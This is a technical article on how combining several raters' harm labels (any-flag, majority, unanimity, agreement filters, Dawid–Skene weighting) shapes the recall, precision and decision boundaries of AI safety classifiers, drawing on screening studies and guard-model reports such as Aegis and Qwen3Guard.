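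For harm labels, the theorem applies separately to harmful items, where *p* is the raters' recall, and to harmless ones, where *p* is 1 − f. When *p* is below 1/2, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. For example, if each rater catches only 40% of some subtle harm, a majority of three catches 35% and a majority of five catches 32%. The any-flag rule catches 78% with three raters and 92% with five. Overall recall can hide this problem, because raters who catch 80% of all harm may still catch less than half of one kind.

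The theorem also needs the voters to err independently, which is harder to guarantee. Suppose 50 of the 500 harmful items use a coded phrase that none of the raters knows, and each rater catches eight ninths of the rest. Every rater's recall is still 80%, so the formula predicts that the any-flag rule will miss 4 items. It will actually miss about 51, and adding similar raters cannot raise recall above 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible.

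With two raters the loss has a simple formula. The recall of the any-flag rule is

1 − ((1 − r)² + c)

where *c* is the covariance between the two raters' misses. When c = 0, two raters with 80% recall reach 96% together. When they miss exactly the same items, *c* is r(1 − r) = 0.16, recall is 80%, and the second rater has added nothing.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a stool test for bowel cancer that caught 90% of cancers and cleared 90.1% of healthy patients. If a repeat test had erred independently, accepting either positive would have caught 99% of cancers. But the repeat test missed the same cancer as the first, so the combined figure stayed at 90%, while another 48 of the 1,299 healthy patients tested positive. The 90% is very uncertain because there were only 10 cancers. The two tests' results were also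 substantially correlated among healthy patients (0.48), and that estimate rests on far more data.

Shared errors affect false alarms too. If raters all wrongly flag the same harmless items, the any-flag rule produces fewer false alarms than the formula predicts and the unanimity rule removes fewer of them, so all the rules give more similar results. Böttcher and colleagues use bounds that hold for any pattern of dependence. For three raters with 80% recall, the bounds are 80% to 100% for the any-flag rule's recall and 40% to 80% for the unanimity rule's.

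Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. In labelling, training all raters with the same guide and examples improves their judgement but also gives them the same blind spots. A team can look for these by having raters label items it already knows are harmful. If three raters each catch 80% of these items and their errors are independent, all three should miss the same item only 0.8% of the time. If all three miss the same 5% of items, a fourth rater with the same training will probably miss most of those too, and the team would do better to recruit someone with different knowledge.

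### Arguments for and against acting on one flag

The any-flag rule makes most sense in high-stakes screening. One rater may recognise a coded phrase or a dangerous chemical step that the others don't know, and a majority vote would discard that rater's flag. False alarms are also easier to correct than misses, because someone can review the flagged items later but nobody is likely to look again at an item that the rule has cleared.

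Requiring every rater to flag an item can miss many real cases, as breast screening shows. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women in Norway whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, 697 (23%) had looked suspicious to only one of the two radiologists, so a unanimity rule would have missed them.

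The main argument against the any-flag rule is that it leads to over-blocking. In the worked example, the rule labels more than a quarter of harmless items harmful, and a classifier trained on those labels may learn to block similar messages. These false alarms will probably cluster around topics such as medicine, sex and crime, which cautious raters are quick to flag but people have legitimate reasons to ask about.

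The any-flag rule also lets one careless or hostile rater decide an item's label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve raters, two of them adversarial. Suppose a safety team sent each item to three raters chosen at random from such a pool, and the two adversarial raters flagged everything. About 45% of items would reach at least one of them. The false-alarm rate would rise from 27% to 60% under the any-flag rule, and from 3% to 14% under majority voting.

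Under the unanimity rule, by contrast, one inattentive rater can clear any item. The rule suits decisions where a false accusation is worse than a miss, such as automatically banning a user. As a general labelling rule it misses too much harm, and it can make a safety method look better in tests. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which evaluates a way to restore safety in fine-tuned models, compared five rules on the votes of the same three language-model judges. One rule counted a reply to a harmful request as a refusal if any judge called it one, so a reply failed only if no judge did. On models with 1–2 billion parameters, this rule made the method look more effective than a majority vote did. The researchers used the majority vote for their headline results and called the rejected rule "any-vote", although it is the unanimity rule when the label is harm. Readers of such papers should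 therefore check which label a single vote can trigger.

High precision can make a system look better than it is if a team checks only the items the system labelled. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that most human raters agreed with 84% of the social network's harm labels, but that the service had labelled only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample.

### A second look at lone flags

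The usual fix for the any-flag rule is to have someone check the items that only one rater flagged. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes a similar approach in disease-control programmes, which use a very sensitive test first and then give a more specific one only to people who test positive.

In the worked example, 2,356 items have only one flag. Suppose a fourth rater, no better than the others, judges just these items, and the team labels an item harmful if that rater flags it too. The fourth rater confirms about 38 of the 48 harmful items and wrongly flags 231 of the harmless ones. Including the items that already had two or three flags, recall is 97.3% and precision is 49%, with 8% more judgements. The labels are the same as if four raters had judged every item and two flags were enough. Ignoring the extra judgements, the plain any-flag rule is now better only if a miss is more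 than 216 times as bad as a false alarm.

The calculation again assumes independence, and screening data suggest that real second reviews miss more than it predicts. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, had two radiographers and two radiologists read 106,093 mammograms in the Netherlands. The radiographers flagged 713 that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists then reviewed these, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and referred 122 women, 36 of whom had cancer. Another 28 cancers were found later among the women they did not refer. The second review caught only 36 of 64 cancers (56%), perhaps because the reviewers had the same training as the radiologists who had passed the scans. It did prevent many needless referrals. Acting on every flag would have raised recall from 73.2% to 76.9% but lowered precision from 36% to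 about 27%. If the fourth rater in the worked example also caught only 56% of the harm among lone flags, overall recall would be 95%.

In Norway, the radiologists disagreed about 35,818 women and discussed each case, bringing in a third colleague if they couldn't agree. They recalled a quarter of these women, and that quarter included the 697 cancers. Nine in ten of the women whose cases they dismissed had initially split the radiologists. The dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before the next screening, compared with women whom both radiologists had initially cleared. Some of those cancers may have developed after the scan, but a dismissed flag evidently still helped predict cancer. A safety team can make use of dismissed flags with little effort by recording which items had a lone flag that the second look overturned, and sampling those items more heavily when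 it audits its labels.

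## What a safety classifier learns from each rule

A safety classifier learns how often similar messages were labelled harmful, rather than memorising each message's label, so its errors can be quite different from those in its training labels.

### From flag share to decision boundary

Suppose a team draws three raters independently from a large population, and let *p* be an item's flag share. The chance that the item ends up with a harmful label follows from the recall formulas for three raters, with *p* in place of *r*:

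- any-flag rule: 1 − (1 − p)³
- majority rule: 3p² − 2p³
- unanimity rule: p³

Training pushes the classifier's score towards these chances. The usual penalty, log loss, is −log *s* when the label is harmful and −log(1 − s) when it is harmless, where *s* is the score between 0 and 1. If items of some kind get the harmful label with probability *q*, the average penalty is −q log *s* − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Its slope is −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s = q. A classifier with enough data and flexibility therefore gives these scores:

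| Flag share | Any-flag | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Most classifiers block a message when its score exceeds 0.5. Under the any-flag rule, the score exceeds 0.5 when (1 − p)³ is below 0.5, which means that p, the share of all raters who would flag the message, is above 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.21. The threshold for p is 0.50 under the majority rule and 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79, under the unanimity rule. If a third of all raters would flag the flat-Earth reply, a classifier trained on any-flag labels would block it, but classifiers trained on majority or unanimity labels would not.

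The rules lead to different decisions only for items with flag shares between 0.21 and 0.79. In the worked example, only 16% of the any-flag rule's harmful labels were correct. Yet all three rules produce a classifier that makes no mistakes if every harmful item in that example has a flag share of 0.8, every harmless item has a flag share of 0.1, and the classifier can tell the two apart from the text. The any-flag rule mislabels 27% of harmless items, but the classifier still learns to call them harmless because the other 73% are labeled correctly.

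Real false alarms are less evenly spread. If 30% of raters would flag frank questions about drug doses, for instance, an any-flag classifier will score them at 0.66 and block them. The derivation also assumes that raters are drawn anew for each item. When the same three people label every item, the classifier learns their policy, which may be very different from the population's.

### Moving the cut-off after training

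All three formulas rise with *p*, so the three ideal classifiers rank every item in the same order. A team that trained on majority labels can get the any-flag boundary by lowering its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.11, or to 0.009 if it trained on unanimity labels. A team that trained on any-flag labels can get the majority boundary by raising its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.875. In this ideal case, the aggregation rule only changes the threshold, which the team can adjust later without relabelling or retraining.

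This stops working when data is limited. If 100 training items have a flag share of 0.1 and another 100 have a flag share of 0.2, the any-flag rule labels about 27 of the first group and 49 of the second as harmful, which is enough to tell the groups apart. The majority rule labels about 3 and 10. The unanimity rule will most likely label none in either group, so a classifier trained on its labels can learn almost nothing about the difference, wherever the team puts the cut-off. A team that knows roughly which boundary it wants should use a rule whose labels vary a lot near that boundary.

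A classifier that misses distinctions in the text can even rank items differently under different rules. Suppose 30% of raters would flag each crude joke in a dataset. Half the posts containing a certain number code are threats that 60% of raters would flag, and the other half are innocent posts that nobody would flag, but the classifier can't tell them apart. Trained on any-flag labels, it scores the jokes at 0.66 and the coded posts at 0.47. Trained on majority labels, it scores the jokes at 0.22 and the coded posts at 0.32. Because the order reverses, changing the cut-off can't turn one classifier into the other. Both kinds of post have an average flag share of 0.30, but the any-flag rule puts more weight on mild, widespread disapproval, while the majority rule puts more on content that most raters would condemn.

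The adjusted cut-offs also assume calibration, meaning that items with a score of 0.11 get the harmful label 11% of the time. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested 19 guardrails on their benchmark *POLY-GUARD*, write that there is no clear evidence that the word probabilities of guard models built on language models are calibrated in this way. They add that many commercial guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't give users a score. Teams that can see the scores should probably choose the cut-off by checking it against items that many raters have judged, because the formula is less accurate when the scores are poorly calibrated.

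### Different numbers of raters per item

With *n* raters, the any-flag boundary is 1 − 0.5^(1/n), so it depends on how many people happened to judge each item.

| Raters per item | Any-flag boundary | Majority boundary | Unanimity boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Under the any-flag rule, an item with a flag share of 0.2 is labeled harmful 36% of the time with two raters and 67% of the time with five. If half the dataset has two raters per item and half has five, and the number of raters is unrelated to the content, the classifier learns the average of the two probabilities. Its boundary is then a flag share of 0.19 for every message, although nobody chose that value.

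The damage is worse when the number of raters varies with the content. Suppose a team wants to take more care over medical questions, so it sends them to five raters and everything else to two. A classifier trained on the any-flag labels will block medical messages with a flag share above 0.13, but other messages only above 0.29. The extra raters therefore make the filter much more likely to block medical questions. If the team has kept only the final labels and not the individual votes, it cannot detect this problem from the data.

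The majority boundary stays at 0.50 for any odd number of raters. With an even number, the team also has to decide how to label ties. In the table, ties count as harmless, which makes the classifier more lenient.

The number of judgements often varies between items. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, asked for at least three judgements of each item in NVIDIA's content-safety dataset and collected 86,736 for 26,541 items, an average of 3.3. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, wanted five crowdworkers to judge whether each tweet was offensive, and removed tweets that had fewer than five judgements after quality checks. An alternative that can keep such tweets is to draw the same number of judgements at random from every item before applying the rule.

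### What an agreement filter removes

With three raters, an agreement filter keeps an item with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. Among the kept items with flag share *p*, the share labelled harmful is

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

This equals 0.5 when p = 0.5, so an ideal classifier trained on the filtered data has the same boundary as one trained on majority labels. But its scores are more extreme, because the odds of a harmful label are the cube of the odds of a single flag. An item that 30% of raters would not flag (p = 0.7) gets a score of 0.93, compared with 0.78 under the majority rule.

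In practice the bigger problem is that few examples remain near the boundary. The three-rater filter drops 75% of items with a flag share of 0.5 but only 27% of items with a flag share of 0.1. With five raters, it drops 94% and 41%. A classifier trained on what remains has to extrapolate from clear cases, which many different boundaries can separate equally well. For instance, if all the clear insults contain swear words, the classifier can fit the training data by looking only for swear words. The filter probably removed the politely worded insults that would have corrected this.

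The filter also changes the proportion of harmful items. Leonardelli and colleagues chose which tweets to label by running five classifiers over about 400,000 tweets and oversampling the ones on which the classifiers disagreed. They then estimated how crowdworkers' votes would have been distributed across the full 400,000. Applying each rule to their estimates gives:

| Rule, with five raters | Share of tweets kept | Share of kept tweets labelled offensive |
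|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 100% | 35% |
| Majority | 100% | 11% |
| Unanimity | 100% | 3% |
| Agreement filter | 69% | 5% |

The filter discards 70% of the tweets that a majority would call offensive but only 26% of the others, because raters disagree more often about offensive tweets than about inoffensive ones.

When a text is unclear, a classifier's score depends more on the overall proportion of each label in its training data. In these data the filter cuts the odds that a random tweet carries the offensive label from 0.13 to 0.05, so an unclear tweet needs about two and a half times as much evidence to reach a score of 0.5. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from the Qwen team, describes a similar effect. Doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from an equal mix made the model more permissive, and some borderline test items moved from unsafe to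 safe. The arithmetic predicts this shift, because doubling the number of harmless examples halves the odds of a harmful label. That would move a three-rater majority boundary from a flag share of 0.50 to about 0.61. A team that filters can restore the original proportion by reweighting the classes, but that won't bring back the missing borderline examples.

Strict filters can also discard a lot of data. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 32,460 items and accepted a label only when all three agreed. The models did not all agree on 12,327 items (38%), which the team sent to human reviewers. An agreement filter would have dropped all of these items. The models had to agree on the category of harm as well as on whether an item was harmful, so a filter on the safe-or-unsafe label alone would have dropped fewer.

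### Training on agreed and disputed tweets

Earlier research mostly favoured filtering out items that raters disagreed on. Leonardelli and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which hard training cases made a model worse at classifying easy ones, and a 2015 study in which removing low-agreement items helped on four of five tasks. They tested whether filtering also helps with offensive language, where they expected disagreement to reflect real differences in interpretation.

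They sorted their labelled tweets by whether the five raters had split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and used the majority vote as the label. From each group they took 900 training tweets, divided evenly between offensive and inoffensive and across three topics (Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter). They then fine-tuned BERT, a small and now very dated language model, and measured its F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), on other tweets.

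| Votes on the training tweets | Training tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| 3–2, labels replaced at random | 900 | 0.505 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| All three groups | 2,700 | 0.745 |

On this measure, a classifier trained on the 900 unanimous tweets did as well as one trained on all 2,700, which included tweets with split votes. The 3–2 labels were still much better than random ones, which Leonardelli and colleagues take as evidence that those votes carry information.

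Both findings make sense if a 3–2 vote is a weak estimate of the whole population's opinion. If the share of people who would flag an item were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the majority of the population would agree with 66% of 3–2 votes, 89% of 4–1 votes and 98% of 5–0 votes. About a third of the 3–2 labels would then be wrong even if every rater had answered carefully.

The case for dropping the 3–2 tweets is weaker than it appears from the table. Dropping them raised F1 from 0.745 to 0.755 on average, but lowered it from 0.742 to 0.732 on election tweets. When the researchers first trained BERT on a larger set of abusive tweets, the average gain shrank to 0.004. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, dropping the 3–2 tweets again added about 0.01. They don't report how much the scores varied between training runs, so differences this small could be due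 to chance.

The experiment also couldn't show how losing 70% of the offensive tweets to a filter affects a classifier, because every training set was half offensive. Average F1 doesn't show where the boundary ended up either, although all the models did much worse on test tweets that had split the raters. The results support removing items with near-even splits when a team has few raters per item and mainly cares about clear cases. They are poor evidence for requiring unanimity, since the 4–1 tweets were almost as useful as the 5–0 ones and adding them to the training set helped slightly.

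### Aegis: one ambiguous category, two guard models

Raters for NVIDIA's Aegis dataset could label a conversation "Needs Caution" when it was ambiguous, and about 13% of the items have this label. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, on 11,000 items. They counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe for the Defensive version and as safe for the Permissive version. This choice resembles a vote threshold because it determines whether ambiguous conversations count as safe or unsafe.

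Their main comparison gives F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs and depends only on how a model ranks the items:

| Test set | AUPRC, Defensive | AUPRC, Permissive | F1, Defensive | F1, Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

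The areas under the precision-recall curves (AUPRC) are almost identical, while the F1 scores differ by up to 0.09. This is roughly what we would expect if the choice of label mainly moved a threshold, but it isn't proof, because two different curves can enclose the same area. Bassani and Sanchez stopped using AUPRC in *GuardBench*, a benchmark covering 40 safety datasets, because they found that it overemphasised precision and hid significant differences.

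The Defensive version scores higher than the Permissive one on Aegis and lower on the other two test sets, probably because the test sets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The Aegis result also depends on how the testers count ambiguous items. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports, citing one of the Aegis researchers, that evaluations always treat them as unsafe. The test set has 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous items. A Permissive model that had learned its training labels perfectly would label all 148 ambiguous items safe and get an F1 of only 0.90, while a perfect Defensive model would get 1. Some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.85 therefore probably comes from this scoring rule.

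The main comparison doesn't separate recall from precision. Ghosh and colleagues also report accuracy on SimpleSafetyTests, where accuracy equals recall because all 100 prompts are unsafe. The Defensive version caught all 100 and the Permissive version caught 98. These prompts are obvious cases, so the treatment of ambiguous items should make little difference here.

The gap is much larger on Kang and colleagues' benchmark, which is harder. The Defensive version had higher recall than the Permissive one in all 12 reported areas, by 14 to 36 percentage points. Its recall averaged 66% across the areas, compared with 44% for the Permissive version.

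Precision can be estimated only roughly from their F1 and recall figures, because some areas seem to combine several platforms. On messaging platforms, it is about 76% for the Defensive version and 75% for the Permissive one, and the Defensive version is also slightly more precise in most other areas. This is surprising, because lowering a threshold usually reduces precision. Either the averaging has distorted the figures or the two models differ by more than a threshold. The Defensive version still raised more false alarms. If half the messaging examples were harmful, it would have wrongly blocked about 22% of the harmless ones, compared with about 16% for the Permissive version, so legitimate users would face over a third more wrong blocks.

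Developers at NVIDIA have made different choices for different purposes. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video generator that screens prompts with the Defensive version. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) took a majority vote for a later dataset and trained only a permissive model, leaving the defensive one for future work. They suggest that users of a gaming assistant would tolerate more dark humour than users of a business product.

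### Postponing the choice

Qwen3Guard keeps the middle category in the finished model, so whoever deploys it can decide how to treat borderline content. Its developers split the training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". (The technical report says that the strict models saw extra safe examples, which contradicts its own finding that such examples make a model more permissive. The description may simply have the two recipes swapped.)

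In strict mode, controversial content counts as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The developers compared both modes of a 4-billion-parameter version with a model trained without the middle category. These are F1 scores out of 100 for classifying prompts:

| Test set | No middle category | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
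| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

The better mode beats the two-category model by 5 to 10 points on the first three test sets, but the wrong mode does worse than having no middle category. The headline averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the better mode for each test set, so they overstate how well the model would perform for a team that has to pick a mode in advance. To choose well, a team would first need to label a sample of its own traffic.

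The "controversial" category also contains the items that two models labeled differently, which may not be the items people disagree about. If both models share a blind spot, they will give the same label to an item that human raters would disagree on, and neither mode will treat it as borderline.

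## Giving some raters more weight, and sending split items to a reviewer

A vote threshold counts every rater equally. If a team knows that some raters are more accurate than others, it can give their votes more weight. Suppose a rater who is right 95% of the time flags an item, and two raters who are right 60% of the time clear it. If harmful and harmless items are equally common and the raters err independently, the odds that the item is harmful are

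(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² = 19 × 4/9 ≈ 8.4

or a probability of about 89%, although the majority rule would label the item harmless. The accurate rater's vote is worth so much that it would take eight of the weaker raters to outvote it.

The result also depends on how common harm is. If only 5% of items are harmful, the odds of harm start at 1/19, and the same three votes raise them to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. The harmful label is then worth choosing only if a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

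### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Teams rarely know how accurate their raters are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene were interested in patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

Raters' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree with each other, even when the correct labels are unknown. Suppose A and B agree on 59% of items, A and C also agree on 59%, and B and C agree on only 52%. We can rescale each accuracy and agreement rate to 2 × rate − 1, so that a rater who guesses has an accuracy score of 0 and a perfect rater has a score of 1. If errors are independent and equally likely on harmful and harmless items, two raters' agreement score is the product of their accuracy scores. The three agreement scores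 are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, so if all three raters do better than guessing, A's accuracy score is √(0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04) = 0.9. A is therefore right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time.

The Dawid–Skene method extends this idea to any number of raters and gives each one a table of error rates. For harm labels, each rater *w*'s table needs only two numbers, the recall r_w and the false-alarm rate f_w. The method begins with a guess at the probability pᵢ that each item *i* is harmful, usually the share of its raters who flagged it. It then alternates between two steps.

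**Re-estimate the raters.** Treat the current probabilities as if they were correct, and calculate

- r_w = (sum of pᵢ over items that *w* flagged) / (sum of pᵢ over items that *w* judged)
- f_w = (sum of 1 − pᵢ over items that *w* flagged) / (sum of 1 − pᵢ over items that *w* judged)
- π = the average of pᵢ over all items, which estimates how common harm is.

**Re-estimate the items.** Treat those error rates as correct, and calculate each item's odds of being harmful:

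pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) = π / (1 − π) × (product of r_w / f_w over raters who flagged it) × (product of (1 − r_w) / (1 − f_w) over raters who cleared it)

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Software manuals such as Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* call the first the M-step and the second the E-step.

Here is a small example with three raters and 100 items:

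| Who flagged the item | Items | Starting guess | After one round | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| A and B | 20 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1 |
| C only | 30 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Nobody | 30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the first round, A and B each get an estimated recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, while C gets 69% and 35%. The new weights move the item probabilities towards A's and B's labels, which lowers C's estimated accuracy in the next round. Eventually, the estimates for A and B become perfect and those for C match a rater who flags half of all items at random, so C's votes no longer count. The final labels for these 100 items match a majority vote, but the weights would change the label on another item where C and a second random rater outvoted A.

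With two numbers per rater, the method can weight flags and clearances differently. If a rater flags half of the harmful items but only 1% of the harmless ones, each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 50, while each clearance roughly halves them.

*Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022) describes several related methods. One also estimates each item's difficulty. Another is up to eight times faster because it assigns each item a single label in every round instead of a probability. FlyingSquid calculates accuracies directly from the agreement among three raters, much like the square-root formula above.

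### Does weighting beat a majority vote?

The clearest gains come from a simulation. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated five expert raters with accuracies of 85% to 97%, five mediocre ones at 58% to 72%, and the two adversarial ones at 35% to 50%. It combined their votes in different ways and then trained classifiers to decide whether a product name belonged to a category such as milk. These are the results for the most accurate classifier, which used short strings of letters as its features:

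| Votes per item | Correct labels, majority | Correct labels, Dawid–Skene | Classifier F1, majority | Classifier F1, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 87.3% | 94.4% | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% | 0.979 | 0.992 |

Dawid–Skene labels raised the classifier's F1 by 1.2 to 1.8 points (hundredths of F1). The share of correct labels rose more, by six to seven percentage points, but a classifier can average out many random errors in its training labels. A simpler classifier that used whole words gained less than one F1 point.

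This was close to a best case for the method. Every item had a true answer, since coconut milk either belongs in the milk category or it doesn't. The simulation also drew each vote independently using a fixed accuracy for each rater, as Dawid–Skene assumes. Real raters who share a misconception would break the independence assumption. The advantage in correct labels shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points when mediocre raters replaced the two adversarial ones, which suggests weighting helps most when the pool contains some very bad raters.

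The study also tested a simpler weighting rule that its author had used in production. Every rater started with a weight of 1, gained 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted consensus and lost 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. The rule barely improved on majority voting, because the weight of anyone who agreed with the consensus more than half the time drifted up to the maximum. With three votes per item, even the adversarial raters ended with a median weight of 1.9. A team that wants a simple reliability score would do better to weight each rater by the log-odds of their accuracy, log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).

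Shin and Schoenauer Sebag tested weighting on real votes. They wanted to identify "marginally abusive" tweets, which Twitter might leave up but not recommend to people who don't follow the author. Their training set had about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million judgements, with a median of five raters per tweet. They fine-tuned BERT on labels from each method and averaged the results over three training runs:

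| Training labels | AUPRC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.689 | 0.005 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.689 | 0.005 |
| Snorkel | 0.675 | 0.003 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.658 | 0.002 |

Dawid–Skene therefore made no difference on this measure, and the other two weighting methods, including Snorkel, which also estimates raters' accuracies from their agreement, were significantly worse. Dawid–Skene was slightly but significantly worse than majority voting on a second measure, the chance that the classifier scores a random abusive tweet above a random acceptable one (97.9% compared with 98.2%).

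Dawid–Skene likely beat the other two methods because they estimate raters' accuracies differently. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that it did better because it assumes full independence between raters. That can't be the reason, since all three methods assume that raters are independent once the true label is given. Full independence would make no sense, because raters who are any good agree with each other more often than chance.

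The experiment favored majority voting because the test labels were themselves majority votes. If Dawid–Skene had correctly overruled the majority on some training tweets, a classifier that learned from those corrections could have scored lower as a result. Better labels also had little room to improve the classifier, because the researchers had so much data that training on 80% of it worked about as well. The results show that weighting didn't help predict the majority label, but they don't show which labels were closer to the truth.

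*Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had better reference labels. Five crowdworkers marked the advice in each set of replies on two Reddit forums, and experts settled on labels for a sample of the sentences. On the parenting forum, Dawid–Skene labels had a kappa of 0.669 with the experts' labels, compared with 0.620 for majority labels. On the general advice forum, the figures were 0.681 and 0.680. The parenting result looks encouraging but rests on only 203 sentences, and a kappa difference of 0.05 in that sample amounts to about four sentences. The researchers had already removed workers whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's, which probably left less for the weights to correct.

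On this evidence, majority voting is a reasonable default for a pool of screened raters. Weighting is more promising when raters vary widely in accuracy, each judges many items, and the items have right answers.

### When the weights are wrong

Estimated weights can be very inaccurate if each rater has judged only a few items. If 5% of a dataset's items are harmful, a rater who has judged 100 items has seen about five harmful ones. Even if the team knew which five they were, the 95% confidence interval for the recall of a rater who flagged four of them would run from 28% to 99%.

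More data doesn't always solve this. In the earlier example, A's estimated accuracy of 95% depended on B and C agreeing on 52% of items. Suppose they had judged 1,000 items together and happened to agree on 53.6%, one standard error higher. The square-root formula would then give A an accuracy of 84%. If they had agreed on 50.4%, it would give an impossible 151%. Weak raters provide little information about other raters' accuracy, although having many of them helps.

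Shin and Schoenauer Sebag found that raters with few judgements tended to have lower estimated accuracy. They couldn't tell whether these raters were inexperienced or their accuracy estimates were unstable. In their main experiments they dropped anyone with fewer than 2,000 judgements. Keeping only the 200 busiest of 248 raters removed almost none of the data, and both majority voting and Dawid–Skene scored higher with this smaller pool than with the full one.

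**Shared errors** are harder to detect. In the 100-item example, A and B were estimated to be perfect because they always agreed. They would also always agree if both scanned for swear words and never read the posts. C might then be the only careful reader, but C's votes would have no effect. The method is also overconfident when raters share errors, because it assumes their errors are independent. If two raters who are each right 80% of the time always give the same answer, their two flags provide no more evidence than one, so with even prior odds the probability of harm is 80%. Treating the flags as independent gives 94%.

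The method treats raters who consistently hold a minority view as incompetent, which is its most serious problem for safety data. Suppose ten raters judge 1,000 posts. Each rater flags 90% of the 100 plainly harmful posts and 1% of the 800 plainly harmless ones. The remaining 100 posts are jokes about a religious group. Two raters find these hateful and each flag 90%, while the other eight each flag 1%.

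Dawid–Skene will label the jokes harmless, as a majority vote would. But it will also estimate the two raters' false-alarm rate at about 11%, compared with 1% for the other eight. A flag from one of the eight will then multiply the odds of harm by 90, and a flag from one of the two by only about 8. This lower weight applies to every post the two raters judge, including instructions for making a bomb, which they recognise as well as the others do. A majority vote would give their flags the same weight as anyone else's.

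In extreme cases, the method reverses a rater's votes. If it estimates that someone is right only 35% of the time, a flag from that person roughly halves the odds that the item is harmful. This is useful against raters who mislabel items on purpose, but it would be a strange way to treat someone who sincerely disagrees with the majority.

People usually reply that many labelling tasks have written rules. Klie and colleagues define a label as accurate if it follows the guidelines and matches the desired outcome. If the policy clearly allows jokes about religion, the two raters are applying their own policy instead of the team's, and it is fair to give their flags less weight.

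Dawid–Skene compares raters with a consensus, not with the guidelines. If the policy prohibits the jokes and eight of ten raters have overlooked that clause, the method will give less weight to the two who read it. A team with a written policy can avoid this by measuring each rater's recall and false-alarm rate on items that the policy plainly decides. It can then use those rates in the formula for the item odds without re-estimating them. The check items need to cover each important kind of harm, because a single pair of rates doesn't show whether a rater judges jokes better or worse than bomb-making instructions. If the policy doesn't settle the question, better estimates of accuracy won't help, and the team has a reason to keep the split in the training target or model raters individually.

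### Paying someone to settle the splits

In adjudication, one reviewer alone decides the label for each split item. This takes little time when splits are rare, and it works best when the reviewer knows the policy better than the original raters do.

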